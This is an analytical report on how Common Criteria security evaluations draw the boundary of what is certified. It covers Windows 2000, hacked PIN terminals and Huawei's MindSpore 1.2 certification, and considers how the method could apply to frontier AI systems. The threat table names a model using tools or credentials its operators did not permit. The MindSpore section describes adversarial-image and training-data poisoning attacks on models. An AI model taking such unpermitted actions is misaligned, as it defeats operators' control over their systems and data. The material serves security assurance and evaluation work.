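# Drawing the target-of-evaluation boundary for a frontier AI system

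## What a target of evaluation is and how its boundary is drawn

Common Criteria (2022), also published as the international standard ISO/IEC 15408, sets out how accredited laboratories evaluate the security of IT products such as firewalls, operating systems and smart cards. Sun, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Defining Security Requirements with the Common Criteria*, trace the standard to 1994, when the governments of the United States, Canada, Germany, France, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands merged their separate criteria. A laboratory working under the standard examines a target of evaluation, which is a defined set of software, hardware or both. Everything outside the target's boundary is its operational environment, which the laboratory trusts without examining.

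Frontier AI systems are the most capable general-purpose models, together with the hardware and software that run them. As of October 2026 none appears to hold a Common Criteria certificate, although MindSpore 1.2, a software framework for building AI models, received one in 2022 with training and inference outside its boundary. A developer who wanted a certificate for a frontier system would first have to choose the target of evaluation. It could be the file of weights, the learned numbers that hold a model's capabilities. It could also be the serving stack that loads the weights and answers users, the misuse classifiers that screen requests for harmful content, the cluster of machines that trained the model, or the whole company. Any of these could be listed as a certified product, but the certificates would cover very different dangers.

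### Who does what

The developer writes the security target, the document that sets the boundary and lists what the product has to withstand. The developer then chooses and pays an accredited laboratory to check the product against that document. A national scheme reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. Buyers, whom the standard also calls risk owners, use the result to decide whether the product meets their needs. Under a mutual recognition arrangement, a certificate from one member country is recognized in the others. Sun and colleagues counted 31 members in March 2021, of which 17 issued certificates and 14 only accepted them.

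Certificates matter commercially. *SoK* (Patel, 2026), a former evaluator's survey of the ways evaluations go wrong, reports that the United States' national scheme, the National Information Assurance Partnership, controls which products agencies may buy for national security systems. It also reports that an evaluation usually takes months to years and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. Afterward, the scheme publishes the security target and a short certification report, but the laboratory's full technical report stays private. An outsider who wants to know what the laboratory examined therefore has to rely mainly on the security target, which the developer wrote.

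User groups and technical working groups write another kind of document, the protection profile, which sets requirements for a whole category of product before any one product is evaluated. Its use as a remedy for badly drawn boundaries is discussed later.

### From threats to tests

A security target starts with a security problem, which can contain threats, policies and assumptions. A threat is an adverse action by an agent on an asset, such as a paid hacker copying confidential files from a company network. A policy is a rule an organisation imposes, for example a national standard for passwords. An assumption is a condition of the operational environment that the developer takes as true, such as a locked room, trained administrators or no connection to an untrusted network.

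The developer then writes objectives that together address the problem, and divides them between the target and the environment. They restate the objectives for the target as functional requirements, using standardised wording from a catalogue in Part 2 of the standard, so that an evaluator knows precisely what to test and a buyer can compare two products. Objectives for the environment stay in ordinary prose because nobody will test them.

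Assurance requirements, which come from another catalogue, specify how the target will be checked. They can require the laboratory to read design documents and source code, run tests, look for exploitable weaknesses and inspect the physical security of the development site.

A tracing table has to hold all this together. Every threat, policy and assumption needs at least one objective that answers it, and every objective needs something to answer. If the tracing is sound, the argument of the whole document comes down to one conditional:

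*functional requirements met* **and** *environment objectives met* → *every listed threat countered*

The laboratory gathers evidence only for the first condition. Common Criteria states that an evaluation gives no assurance that the operational environment is correct, for three reasons: the method suits IT products and the way developers build them, checking everything takes time and money, and another evaluation may already have covered part of the environment. These reasons are fair, but the conclusion on the right-hand side still requires both conditions, and the buyer is responsible for meeting the second.

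The standard treats the security problem as axiomatic, so how the developer arrived at it falls outside the evaluation. The evaluator checks that the list is coherent and that everything on it is addressed, and may object to an assumption that is unrealistic for the type of product. The general model does not oblige a developer to list a threat unless the developer claims conformance to a protection profile that contains it.

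### Physical and logical scope

The 2022 edition defines the target as a "set of software, firmware and/or hardware possibly accompanied by guidance" that is the subject of an evaluation. The target may be a product, part of a product, several products together, or a one-off technology that will never become a product. The standard's examples range from a complete local network, with its terminals and servers, to the cryptographic co-processor of a single chip. Another example is a smart-card chip excluding its cryptographic processor.

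In return for this freedom, the developer must describe the target in two ways. The physical scope lists the hardware, firmware, software and guidance documents that make up the target. The logical scope describes its main functions and security features. Together, they must leave "no doubt on whether a certain part or feature" is inside the target. This is harder when the target is closely integrated with things outside it, as a co-processor is with the rest of its chip.

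There are also rules against misleading buyers. Nobody should present the evaluation of a part as the evaluation of the whole, and the target's name may not hide that major parts were not examined. One of the standard's examples of a misleading label is calling a product a "firewall" when it is secure only if everyone who can connect through it is benign. Even so, public catalogues often list the product rather than the target, so a listing does not show that a laboratory examined the whole product.

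The boundary also covers settings. Most products allow many configurations, some of them insecure. The guidance, which is part of the target, limits the choice to the evaluated configuration, the exact version and settings the certificate applies to. If the guidance permits several configurations, each must meet the requirements.

ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), the fifth edition of Part 1, appeared in May 2026. Its foreword lists reviewed and updated terminology, clearer rules on claiming conformance and the correction of mistakes among the main changes. The clauses on boundaries and on the operational environment keep their titles and numbers, and the introduction repeats the earlier warning that unsuitable methods, irrelevant security properties or inappropriate products can make the results of an evaluation meaningless. None of this suggests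 a change in how boundaries work. However, a developer writing a security target today should take the definition of the target of evaluation from the fifth edition, since the wording quoted above is from the 2022 edition.

### What a certificate claims

A certificate means only that a laboratory examined this version of the product, in this configuration, against the requirements in this security target, using the common methodology, and that a national scheme reviewed the work. As Patel points out, it does not guarantee that the product is free of vulnerabilities. It also does not cover features outside the boundary, other configurations, or the next software version. A vendor can therefore hold a certificate for a product even if no evaluator examined its most-used features.

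Before relying on the evaluation, the buyer has to check that the security problem in the security target matches their own, that their premises and systems satisfy the objectives for the environment, and that whoever installs the product follows the guidance. If any of these fails, the standard advises that the buyer cannot rely on the assurance. If somebody later finds a new flaw in a certified product, the developer can repair the product or rewrite the security target so that the flaw falls outside the scope of the evaluation. The standard allows both, but notes that the old results may no longer be valid in either case.

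Buyers tend to notice the assurance level first. The levels run from EAL1 to EAL7, and each is a predefined package of assurance requirements. A higher level means closer scrutiny of the target, with more design evidence and a more capable attacker assumed, but it doesn't change how much the target includes. According to a note in the standard, assurance requirements concern whether the target meets its security target and play no part in covering the threats.

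Suppose the target is only the address-translation part of a firewall, which is another of the standard's examples. An EAL6 evaluation would examine that part much more rigorously than an EAL2 evaluation would examine a complete firewall, but a buyer still couldn't learn from the certificate whether the firewall blocks hostile traffic. A developer can raise the level and shrink the target in the same document. Sun and colleagues accept that a higher level means a more secure product only when the two products have the same, necessary security features. The American scheme has dropped the levels and holds every product in a category to the same protection profile.

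Even a deep evaluation can miss flaws, wherever the boundary is drawn. Researchers found the ROCA vulnerability in chips certified at high assurance levels, despite analysis that was supposed to show resistance to highly capable attackers.

### Three ways to draw the boundary badly

Patel sorts evaluation failures into nine classes. The earliest in the process is drawing the boundary in the wrong place, which takes three forms.

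If the boundary is too broad, the developer must give the laboratory design documents and test access for components it does not control, such as a third-party software library bundled into the product. The evaluation then stalls because nobody involved can produce that evidence.

The boundary of a target of evaluation can be too narrow. The evaluation may then go smoothly, but the certificate leaves out the parts that customers rely on, and buyers rarely check what it covers.

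Delegation is the subtlest way to narrow an evaluation. The boundary looks reasonable, but the security target assigns one security function after another to the operational environment, so the laboratory no longer evaluates them. Each delegation may be sensible on its own, but enough of them leave little to evaluate.

Patel blames organisations more than technology. Either marketing wants to certify as much as possible or a consultant looks for the smallest claim that will pass, and they settle the scope before anyone asks whether the developer can produce evidence for everything in it. He cites two published security targets as signs of the resulting revisions. The revision history of one records that the developer enlarged the boundary in response to the certifier's comments. In the other, the developer removed requirements in one revision and added components in a later one.

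The standard's own rules also connect the failures. When a developer cannot obtain evidence about a third-party component, the standard directs the developer to place the component in the operational environment and state as an objective that it works as intended. This lets a stalled evaluation continue by turning a boundary that was too broad into a delegation.

Patel based this classification on published documents and on his own work at one American laboratory, under one national scheme, between 2019 and 2021. He makes no claim about how often any of the failures occurs, so his paper is not evidence that narrow boundaries are common. But anyone can confirm from the text of the standard that it permits them.

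### A login product, twice

A hypothetical product protects a company's payroll application. Staff enter a name and password, and the product grants or refuses access. The threat is that someone without an account reads the payroll records.

In one version the product stores the passwords and checks them itself. Its security target would contain a line like this:

> **Requirement:** The product shall verify each user's password before opening the payroll application, and shall block an account after five wrong attempts.

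An evaluator can test whether an account locks after five wrong passwords. She enters a wrong password and sees a refusal, enters it four more times and sees the account locked, then confirms that the correct password no longer works.

In the other version the company already runs a directory, a central server that holds the accounts of all its staff. The product forwards the name and password to the directory and acts on the reply. The developer draws the boundary around the product alone, and the line becomes:

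> **Assumption:** The directory verifies each user's password correctly, and blocks an account after five wrong attempts.

Common Criteria treats assumptions as true during an evaluation, and evaluators do not test them. Suppose a product that protects payroll records relies on the customer's directory to check passwords, and the evaluation assumes that the directory does this correctly. The evaluator would set up a directory in the laboratory, because the product needs one to run, and would pass the product after confirming that it refuses entry whenever the directory does. If the customer's own directory accepts an empty password, anybody who knows a colleague's user name can open the payroll records, even though the product does exactly what its certificate claims.

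No gap appears in the paperwork because the threat traces to an objective for the target (act on the directory's reply) and one for the environment (check the password properly), which together counter it.

A developer may make assumptions about the environment but not about the target. In the version with its own password store, the password check is part of the target, so the developer could not assume that it works. Moving the check into the environment allows that assumption.

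Many companies still have good reasons to choose the second design, which keeps passwords in one place, and a careful buyer could choose a directory with its own certificate. But the directory's evaluation would be separate, and two certificates do not automatically cover the combined system. The standard mentions the case of an application that uses an external directory server, and cautions that assumptions made about a component might not hold once the two are connected. Its formal techniques for combining evaluations cover components stacked in layers, but do not explicitly cover two components that communicate over a network.

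### Five test threats

Comparing boundaries for a frontier AI system requires considering the same threats for each one, and this report uses the five below. The list is this report's own and does not come from any standard or protection profile, and another author could defend a different one. The table describes each threat in the standard's terms, as an agent, an asset and an adverse action.

| Test threat | Agent | Asset | Adverse action |
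|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights by an outsider | An intruder with no authorised access | The weights | Breaks into a machine that holds the file and copies it |
| Copying by an insider | An employee or contractor | The weights | Copies the file using access that the job requires |
| Copying of capabilities through normal access | A customer, perhaps with many accounts | What the model can do | Collects answers in bulk and trains another model on them |
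| Harmful use by a customer | A customer | The safety of other people | Gets the model's help with, say, a cyberattack |
| Unauthorised action by the model itself | The model | Systems and data within its reach | Uses tools or credentials in ways its operators did not permit |

The standard was made for threats such as theft by an outsider. It mainly covers the disclosure, alteration and loss of assets that the target's owner presumably values, and model weights are such an asset. Copying by an insider is also a familiar threat, though security targets often exclude it through an assumption that staff are trustworthy.

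Harmful use fits less well because a person harmed by a customer is neither the target's owner nor something the owner possesses. A developer could still list the threat by treating safe use of its service as something it values, but the standard does not require this.

Treating the model as a threat agent fits the standard, which counts computer processes among its examples of threat agents and covers risks that arise from non-human activity. Because the standard bans assumptions about the target, a developer that places the model inside the boundary may not assume that it behaves well. The developer must either claim that it does and submit to tests, or leave the threat off the list.

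Under any certificate, a threat has one of three statuses. It is **claimed** if the security target lists it and sets requirements for the target of evaluation to counter it, and the laboratory tested those requirements. It is **assumed** if the security target assigns it to the operational environment. It is **unmentioned** if the security target does not contain it. One threat can be partly claimed and partly assumed. In the second login product, for example, refusing entry when the directory refuses is claimed, and checking the password is assumed.

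Suppose also that the payroll company worries about staff copying records they are entitled to open, and that the security target doesn't mention this threat. A buyer can compare a stated assumption with the real server room or directory, but will notice a missing threat only if they already have it in mind when they read the document.

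## Two older certificates and what their boundaries left out

The payroll product is invented, but real certifications divide the work between target and environment in the same way. In October 2002 the American scheme certified Windows 2000 at EAL4, after what Microsoft (2002) called a "multiyear, multimillion-dollar commitment". In the same press release Richard Clarke, chair of the President's Critical Infrastructure Protection Board, said the certificate gave customers in government and business a higher level of assurance. The security target and the scheme's report are now public, so anyone can check what that assurance was based on.

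### What the Windows 2000 evaluation covered

Microsoft's *Windows 2000 Security Target* (2002) draws a broad boundary. The target of evaluation includes the whole operating system, in workstation and server editions, and the computers it runs on, eight models from Compaq and Dell. It can be one machine or a network of machines sharing a set of accounts. The log-in procedure, file permissions, audit logs, account directory, file encryption and encrypted traffic between machines are inside the boundary. Microsoft left out four services it offered for Windows 2000: e-mail, web applications, firewall functions and the issuing of digital certificates. It also left out the network equipment between the machines and assumed that the customer would protect it.

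Microsoft listed nine threats. In seven of them, an unauthorized user gets in, tampers with something or acts without leaving a trace. In the other two, a user picks up data that a previous user left behind, or a hostile program poses as the log-in screen and collects passwords.

Microsoft took its seven assumptions about the conditions Windows would operate in from the National Security Agency's *Controlled Access Protection Profile* (1999), which was based on a class of requirements in the Defense Department's 1985 criteria. NSA meant the profile for a non-hostile and well-managed community of users who needed protection against "inadvertent or casual attempts" to breach security. It ruled out using the profile where protection against determined, well-funded attackers was needed. The profile lists no threats and derives its objectives from three policies: only authorized people use the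 system, they see only what they need to know, and they are accountable for what they do. Under the profile, every system the target communicates with should be under the same management and security policy, and there are no requirements for dealing with systems that are not.

Sorted by the three statuses, some ordinary events in an office come out like this:

| Event | Status under the Windows 2000 certificate |
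|---|---|
| A clerk tries to open a colleague's file without permission | Claimed: Windows has to refuse |
| A fake log-in screen collects passwords | Claimed: Windows has to offer a log-in route that no other program can imitate |
| An administrator abuses the job | Assumed: administrators are neither hostile nor careless |
| A stranger's computer attacks over the Internet | Assumed: all connected systems have the same management |
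| A visitor opens up a server | Assumed: the customer controls access to the building |
| An employee opens an infected e-mail attachment | Unmentioned: no listed threat covers a harmful program that an authorized user starts |

The attachment matters because Windows controls access to a file by comparing the running program's identity with the file's list of permissions. A program that an employee starts carries the employee's identity, so if the program is a virus, it can reach every file that the employee can, while Windows still meets its access-control requirement.

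Buyers worried about their own staff would have found conflicting assumptions about authorized users. Microsoft copied NSA's assumption that they act cooperatively in a benign environment. The American scheme, the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), also called the environment relatively benign in its *Validation Report Microsoft Corporation Windows 2000* (2002), but added that users are not expected to be trustworthy and may try to get around the controls. The nine threats fit NIAP's description better.

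### How people used it

An office that exchanged e-mail with the outside world violated NSA's condition on connected systems, since the machines at the other end belonged to other people. Jonathan Shapiro, who worked on operating-system security at Johns Hopkins University, discussed this on a cryptography mailing list a few days after the announcement. Another member, Adam Shostack, had pointed out that people considered EAL4 products good enough for serious deployment. Shapiro (2002), in *Windows 2000 declared secure*, agreed that businesses thought so, but said they were wrong because attackers routinely broke into such systems. In the same discussion, Chizmadia (2002) thought EAL4 was too low for operating systems that connect to the Internet and said the "true failure" lay in the protection profiles.

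These are specialists' opinions, and nobody in the exchange counted deployments. The Blaster worm of August 2003 is stronger evidence. It spread over the Internet between computers running Windows 2000 and Windows XP, through a flaw in the software that lets a program on one computer call a procedure on another. Microsoft had placed the support for these remote calls inside the target of evaluation, so the evaluation covered the flawed part, but the laboratory missed the flaw. The worm also came from strangers' computers, which the security target had excluded by assumption. Both the vulnerability analysis and the assumption contributed to the failure, and I don't see how to separate their shares cleanly. A customer who then installed Microsoft's fix was no longer running the exact version on the certificate.

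### Shapiro's objection

The best-known criticism of the certificate is Shapiro's essay *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, which translated NSA's language into advice: "Don't hook this to the Internet, don't run e-mail", and install no software unless you trust its developer completely. The Internet warning follows from the assumption about connected systems, and the e-mail warning fits Microsoft's list of exclusions. The software warning goes further than NSA, which wrote only that the profile does not fully address malicious developers and administrators, but the way Windows attaches a user's identity to programs supports it.

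Shapiro was not a neutral judge, because he was building EROS, a research operating system that he expected to reach EAL7. In Microsoft's favour, though, he called the profile the most complete one then standardised for operating systems, and said that commercial Unix-based systems such as Linux were no better on requirements.

He was less accurate about the assurance level. He compared EAL4 to an accounting audit in which the auditor confirms that the paperwork exists but never checks a number, and he claimed that such an evaluation need not examine the software at all. That is wrong for Windows 2000. The assurance requirements in the database entry sec-certs' *Microsoft Windows 2000 Professional, Server, and Advanced Server with SP3 and Q326886* include giving the evaluator a selected part of the source code and an independent search for vulnerabilities, though the search covered only attackers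 of low ability. According to NIAP, evaluators from the laboratory of Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC), a large contractor, ran Microsoft's entire automated test suite on five set-ups and wrote further tests where they thought Microsoft's were thin.

Shapiro (2002), in *Windows 2000 declared secure*, also wondered how anyone could properly have issued an EAL4 result. He recalled that the profile's authors had specified EAL3 as the highest level its requirements could support, but added that he had not read Microsoft's additions and might be mistaken. NSA's overview gives EAL3 as the level consistent with a moderate risk and does not call it a ceiling, so the EAL4 result was probably not a procedural error. The extra effort went into checking Windows more closely against requirements written for a cooperative office.

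Readers still drew conclusions from the number. In *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* (2004), a blogger complained that people kept overstating what an assurance level indicates about a product's security. Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows and Common Criteria* (2003) gave administrators a more modest interpretation, that the product has the security features it advertises and they can configure it to meet a particular profile.

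### The PIN terminals

The most serious gaps in the Windows case were in what the documents assumed, but the problems with shop payment terminals were mostly elsewhere. These terminals are supposed to keep a customer's card data and PIN secret from anyone who tampers with the device. In *Thinking inside the box*, Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson (2008) defeated the protections on two certified and widely used models, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme.

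The attack taps the connection between the card and the terminal. The card sends its details to the terminal, and the terminal sends the customer's PIN to the card for checking. On their University of Cambridge project page, the researchers explain that neither message is encrypted, so a thief gets both. The terminals had tamper switches, but the researchers reached the Ingenico model's data line without forcing the case, through the opening that lets a user change the SIM card. According to IT Pro's *Chip and PIN terminals hacked*, the paper estimated that the attack should have cost $25,000. It took a bent paperclip, a needle, a short length of wire and, with practice, a few minutes.

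The boundary seems to have played little part in this failure. The device exists to keep card details and PINs from a tamperer, and the $25,000 figure shows that somebody had set a price for this kind of attack. The opening was in the terminal's own case. The evaluators who approved these devices had this threat in scope and misjudged it badly, which is a failure of vulnerability analysis. *Failures of Tamper-Proofing in PIN Entry Devices* (Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson, 2009) blames both the design of the devices and the process that certified them.

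A smaller share does belong to the boundary. A terminal can't encrypt its exchange with the card unless the card, which a bank issues, takes part. Anyone who evaluates the terminal alone has to accept the unencrypted line and rely on the casing to protect it. The paper's subtitle, "system-level failures of tamper proofing", suggests that the researchers also saw the problem in how the parts fit together.

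The last issue is the secrecy of the laboratory's report. Publishing it would not have closed the SIM opening, but it would have let outsiders see how the evaluators estimated the attack's cost. Without that detail, the researchers had to ask. They warned those concerned in November 2007, and in February 2008 they sent questions to Visa, Verifone, the British intelligence agency GCHQ, the British payments association APACS, and Ingenico, which did not reply.

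The two terminals were not isolated cases. *How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) traces most of the banking industry's certification standards to the Ware report, which a task force wrote in 1970. In a post of the same title on the Cambridge group's blog, Light Blue Touchpaper, Murdoch explained the article's argument that the industry did not follow the report's recommendations, and that this can explain why nobody found the flaws in certified banking systems earlier.

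### Who pays and who scopes

An economic argument predicts both kinds of failure. A developer that writes its own security target has reason to claim little, because modest claims are cheaper to prove. The developer also picks and pays the laboratory, so laboratories known for finding awkward problems tend to lose work to those that find fewer. If the product later fails, most of the loss falls on people who had no say in the claims or the choice of laboratory.

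Two economic effects make this worse: adverse selection, in which the sellers with the most to hide have the most reason to buy a reassuring label, and moral hazard, in which people who have the label or rely on it take less care than before.

For the Windows evaluation, SAIC prepared the security target for Microsoft, and SAIC's laboratory then evaluated the product against it. NIAP's report also records two disputes over the protection profile, and Microsoft and the laboratory argued on the same side in both.

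NSA had asked for two ways to select audit events, a search after recording and a filter before it. Windows offered only the search. NIAP decided that NSA had meant either one to be enough and that the standard's format had given it no way to write "or". NSA had also required the operating system to test the machine underneath it. Microsoft and SAIC replied that the hardware was inside the target, so the target had nothing underneath it. NIAP accepted this "after considerable discussion". Unexpectedly, widening the boundary had removed a requirement.

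I think both rulings, which NIAP published, are defensible. They show only that a developer and its laboratory can come to share an interest in passing. Independent validators from the Aerospace Corporation followed the evaluation, reviewed successive drafts and accepted SAIC's findings.

The argument is much weaker for the assumptions, which did the most to undermine the Windows certificate. Those came from NSA, a government agency with no product to sell. Microsoft added all nine threats to a profile that had none, along with policies on encrypted communication and on limiting each user's rights. It did choose which profile to claim, and it left out e-mail and web applications. But by Shapiro's own account no better operating-system profile existed, so the unrealistic assumptions about the office came from the government. Some consultants do look for the smallest claim that will pass, as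 Patel describes, but that doesn't seem to be what happened here.

For the PIN terminals, the fee is the more relevant half of the argument. Those paying for an approval did not want to hear about the paperclip attack. Drimer and colleagues stress that bank customers are forced to rely on these devices, and a shopper chooses neither the terminal nor the laboratory. The incentive explains why nobody had a strong reason to look harder, but it doesn't show what happened in the laboratory, because an honest evaluator could also have overlooked the SIM opening.

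### Does it help to read the documents?

A defender of the certification system can reply that none of this is hidden, since a buyer who reads the published security target knows what the certificate covers. Microsoft's *The New Common Criteria Security Evaluation Scheme and the Windows 2000 Evaluation* tells customers that they can compare their own requirements with detailed reports on certified products.

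The reply holds up fairly well for Windows 2000. Microsoft excluded e-mail and firewalls on page 5 of the security target and stated the condition on connected systems on page 13. NSA explained the limits of its profile in plain English in the overview. Shapiro, an expert, needed only one paragraph to see the problem. He wrote his essay around that overview, and he had not yet looked at what Microsoft had added when he raised his doubts on the mailing list.

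Most buyers were not experts, and NIAP had not yet posted the official security target and validation report when Microsoft put up that customer page. The published files have creation dates of 9 and 14 January 2003, more than ten weeks after the press release. Earlier copies may have been available, but a buyer who acted on the announcement probably had little other information.

Buyers who read the conditions also had few options. A company that understood the condition on connected systems could disconnect from the Internet, or carry on and accept that the certificate did not cover its situation. Buying a competitor's system would not have helped if Shapiro was right about the others. Microsoft told customers that it had aimed its recommended settings at achieving certification, and that they should test the settings thoroughly on their own networks first.

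The reply fails for the PIN terminals. Reading the scope helps a buyer when the scope is the problem, but here the problem was the evaluators' judgement of a threat they were supposed to consider. A shop owner who read that an attack ought to cost $25,000 would have bought the terminal with more confidence. Shoppers, whose PINs were at risk, had no reason to see the paperwork.

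## MindSpore 1.2: a certified AI framework with training and inference out of scope

Windows 2000 and the payment terminals had ordinary security functions, such as checking a password or keeping a PIN secret. When Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, sent its AI framework MindSpore for evaluation in the Netherlands, it had to work out the equivalent functions for software that builds learned models. An AI framework is a library that programmers use to define a model, train it on data and run it. PyTorch and TensorFlow are better-known examples.

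The Dutch scheme certified MindSpore 1.2 on 4 April 2022. Huawei's *MindSpore 1.2 Security Target* (2022) sets out the boundary and the requirements, and *Certification Report MindSpore 1.2* (Brown, Slegers and Ton, 2022) summarises the evaluation for the scheme. Huawei sponsored the evaluation, and SGS Brightsight in Delft carried it out. The assurance level is EAL2, augmented with a requirement that the developer has procedures for handling reported flaws. This is the highest level the international arrangement recognises without a collaborative protection profile, and Huawei claimed no protection profile.

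### Training and running models are outside the boundary

Huawei names two "main out of scope unsecured use cases": using MindSpore to define a model and train it on a dataset, and using it to run a trained model on new samples (inference). Most people install a framework to do these two jobs. Brown and colleagues openly repeat both exclusions in their executive summary.

With training and inference excluded, the evaluation covers work on the defences of computer-vision models. The programmer uses MindSpore with MindArmour, an add-on library, to harden a model against manipulated images or to produce manipulated images that fool it. Huawei says the evaluation concerns attack and hardening in general, "not the individual models themselves". If a company hardens its own face-recognition model with MindArmour, the tool is therefore certified, but no evaluator has examined the model.

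Hardening is a kind of training, though. MindArmour retrains the model on manipulated images, and checking whether that helped means running the model on test images, which is inference. The laboratory could not have tested the included uses without also using MindSpore for both excluded ones. Huawei defined the boundary by purpose, and the same code serves both included and excluded uses. Because Huawei wrote no requirement for ordinary training or inference, a pass gives no assurance that MindSpore would, for example, reject a malicious model file or keep one user's training data from another user of the same machine.

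The computers, the operating systems, Python and the NVIDIA software for graphics processors are also outside the boundary, as are fourteen Python libraries that the core component needs. The evaluation covers only part of MindArmour. Huawei describes three modules that have no requirements, so the laboratory had nothing to test them against. One searches for wrong behaviour by feeding a model unusual inputs. Another provides differential privacy, a way of training that limits how much a model reveals about any one training record, and the third measures such leaks.

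### One threat and three assumptions

Huawei lists one threat for MindSpore, compared with the nine Microsoft listed for Windows 2000. The threat is that an attacker alters an image so that it looks the same to a person but the model misclassifies it. For example, a model might label a photograph of a ship as a truck after the attacker changes every pixel by an amount too small to see. Huawei also includes a policy requiring the product to be able to make such images itself, for use against an unprotected model.

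The assumptions cover much more ground:

- **Trusted IT environment.** The machines are configured securely, and no attacker gets logical or physical access to anything stored on them or sent between them.
- **Trusted AI application.** The application uses MindArmour properly, its training data is trustworthy, and it checks the format of incoming data before the model processes it.
- **No retraining at inference time.** The developer does not use the retraining functions while the model is in service.

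Trusting the training data means the evaluation excludes attacks in which somebody plants bad examples so that the model learns a hidden flaw. The ban on retraining is easier to defend, because if a hardened model kept learning while in service, an attacker could feed it images that undid the hardening.

The single threat also occurs during inference, when the attacker presents the image, but Huawei excluded inference from the scope. MindSpore contributes only the hardening done beforehand. The application is responsible for ensuring that the hardening suits the model and reaches it intact, and Huawei assumes that it does. The tracing table still has no gaps, since each row pairs one item with one objective and records "direct coverage".

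Because MindSpore has many uses, Huawei lets developers who are not concerned about manipulated images ignore that threat and the objective attached to it. This makes sense for a library, but it also means that some users run a certified product with no applicable threat.

### Requirements that Huawei wrote itself

The standard's catalogue of functional requirements covers access control, audit logs, encryption and similar matters, but not how accurate a model should be when someone is trying to fool it. Developers may write extended requirements where the catalogue falls short, and Huawei did so by adding a new class called "Artificial Intelligence".

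The class has two families, one for attacks on deep-learning models and one for defences, each with a single requirement written as a template. The defence template requires the product to implement a named technique for named kinds of network, under stated preconditions, and to keep accuracy at a stated figure. The attack template works the same way, except that accuracy has to fall. Huawei fills in the attack template twice, once for attackers who know the model's parameters ("white box") and once for attackers who see only its outputs ("black box").

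These three requirements are the only functional requirements in the security target, and Huawei took none from the catalogue. In describing the class, Huawei names three things an attacker might go after: the model's accuracy, the privacy of its training data and the confidentiality of the model itself. It wrote requirements only for accuracy. For a frontier developer worried about its weights, the relevant requirement would be one on the model's confidentiality. Such a requirement would clearly fit in the class, but nobody has written one.

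Whether such requirements can work at all is an open question. Patel points out that the usual method depends on lists, such as the cipher suites or key sizes claimed for a product, which the evaluator checks one at a time. A model's behaviour is a learned function, and people discover its failures instead of specifying them in advance, so Patel finds it unclear what a requirement for a classifier should contain.

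Huawei got around the problem by listing eleven attack techniques and two defences from the research literature. It applies them to two networks, LeNet5 on the MNIST handwritten digits and ResNet50 on CIFAR10, a set of small colour pictures in ten categories. An evaluator can test these requirements, but they cover only what is on the list, and both networks are tiny compared with a frontier model.

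### How the pass mark works

The ResNet50 model classifies 94.93% of unmodified CIFAR10 images correctly, but its accuracy falls to 0.00% when Huawei attacks it with projected gradient descent. In this attack, someone who knows the model's parameters calculates which direction of change in each pixel increases the model's error, moves the pixel slightly in that direction, and repeats. Huawei's settings allow five rounds, each changing a pixel by at most 4/255 of the brightness range, and keep every pixel within 8/255 of its original value.

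MindArmour then retrains the model for five passes over the data on images attacked in this way. Afterward the model gets 0.4355 of the attacked images right. It also gets worse at untouched images, where accuracy falls to 0.8349. Huawei multiplies both results by 0.8 to get the pass marks:

*attacked images:* 0.8 × 0.4355 = 0.3484

*untouched images:* 0.8 × 0.8349 = 0.6679

The defence passes if the laboratory, using the same settings, measures more than 0.3484 on attacked images and more than 0.6679 on untouched ones. The table shows all four combinations that Huawei reports. The single-step attack works like projected gradient descent but moves each pixel only once.

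| Model and images | Attack | Untouched images, before and after hardening | Attacked images, before and after hardening | Pass mark on attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet5, MNIST digits | Single step | 0.9873, then 0.9835 | 0.3766, then 0.9351 | 0.7481 |
| LeNet5, MNIST digits | Projected gradient | 0.9873, then 0.9786 | 0.1152, then 0.9393 | 0.7514 |
| ResNet50, CIFAR10 | Single step | 0.9493, then 0.8562 | 0.1598, then 0.6041 | 0.4833 |
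| ResNet50, CIFAR10 | Projected gradient | 0.9493, then 0.8349 | 0.0000, then 0.4355 | 0.3484 |

Guessing among ten categories would score about 0.10, so 0.4355 is a real improvement on zero. But Huawei's stated objective is a model with "high image classification accuracy" under attack, and a hardened model could satisfy the bottom row while misclassifying nearly two out of three attacked images.

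The more basic problem is that Huawei set the pass mark at 80% of its own measured result. If the defence had reached only 0.05, the mark would have been 0.04, and the product would have passed just as easily. The test can therefore confirm that the laboratory gets roughly the same number as Huawei, but it can't show that the defence is good enough for any particular use.

Some of this is reasonable. The rule needs some tolerance because retraining involves chance, so two honest runs give slightly different results. Huawei notes that measuring a framework on standard datasets and networks is common practice. Research has also not produced a defence that restores full accuracy against attacks of this kind, so a low figure is not in itself Huawei's fault. These points do not explain why the mark has no fixed minimum or why the tolerance is as large as a fifth.

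MindArmour hardens the model against a five-round attack, and the rule then measures it against a five-round attack of the same size. A model could meet the requirement and still fail against a real attacker who ran fifty rounds or changed the pixels slightly more.

The rule for the attack techniques is similar. If Huawei's attack leaves the model with accuracy *x*, the laboratory's attack counts as effective when it leaves accuracy below *x* + 0.2 × (1 − *x*). For projected gradient descent on ResNet50, *x* is 0 and the threshold is 0.2. For the Carlini-Wagner attack, *x* is 0.6438, so an attack that leaves the model right about 71% of the time still counts as effective.

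### What the laboratory did

SGS Brightsight did more testing than the pass rule required. According to Brown and colleagues, the evaluators repeated all of Huawei's tests and added their own, including tests of whether MindSpore's manipulated images also fool other models. They then attacked the hardened models with manipulated images made in other AI frameworks. This is a better test than the required one because the images did not come from the tool that had hardened the models. The evaluators tested for six weeks, made no physical attacks, and found no exploitable vulnerabilities.

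Brown and colleagues don't give accuracy figures for these attacks, and the full technical report is confidential. The figures matter more here than they would for a firewall because, by Huawei's own measurement, even a hardened ResNet50 misclassifies more than half of the images in one of the listed attacks. The evaluators must have set a threshold between a vulnerability and an acceptable score on the foreign images, but an outsider can't find out what it was.

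The evaluators tested a single configuration, identified only as "MindSpore v1.2". Huawei offers packages for its own Ascend processors, NVIDIA graphics processors and ordinary computers, under several operating systems. Brown and colleagues argue that one configuration represents all of them because the components do not depend on the platform. That is plausible for accuracy scores, since the arithmetic should give much the same results on every platform. The argument would be weaker for flaws in the software that drives each processor, but Huawei had placed that software outside the boundary.

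Under the heading "Clarification of scope", Brown and colleagues write that the evaluation revealed no threats that the evaluated security functions fail to counter. The evaluation listed only one threat and left protection against data theft and poisoned training data to the operational environment. The statement therefore doesn't show that the framework itself can counter those attacks, though a hurried buyer could easily read it that way.

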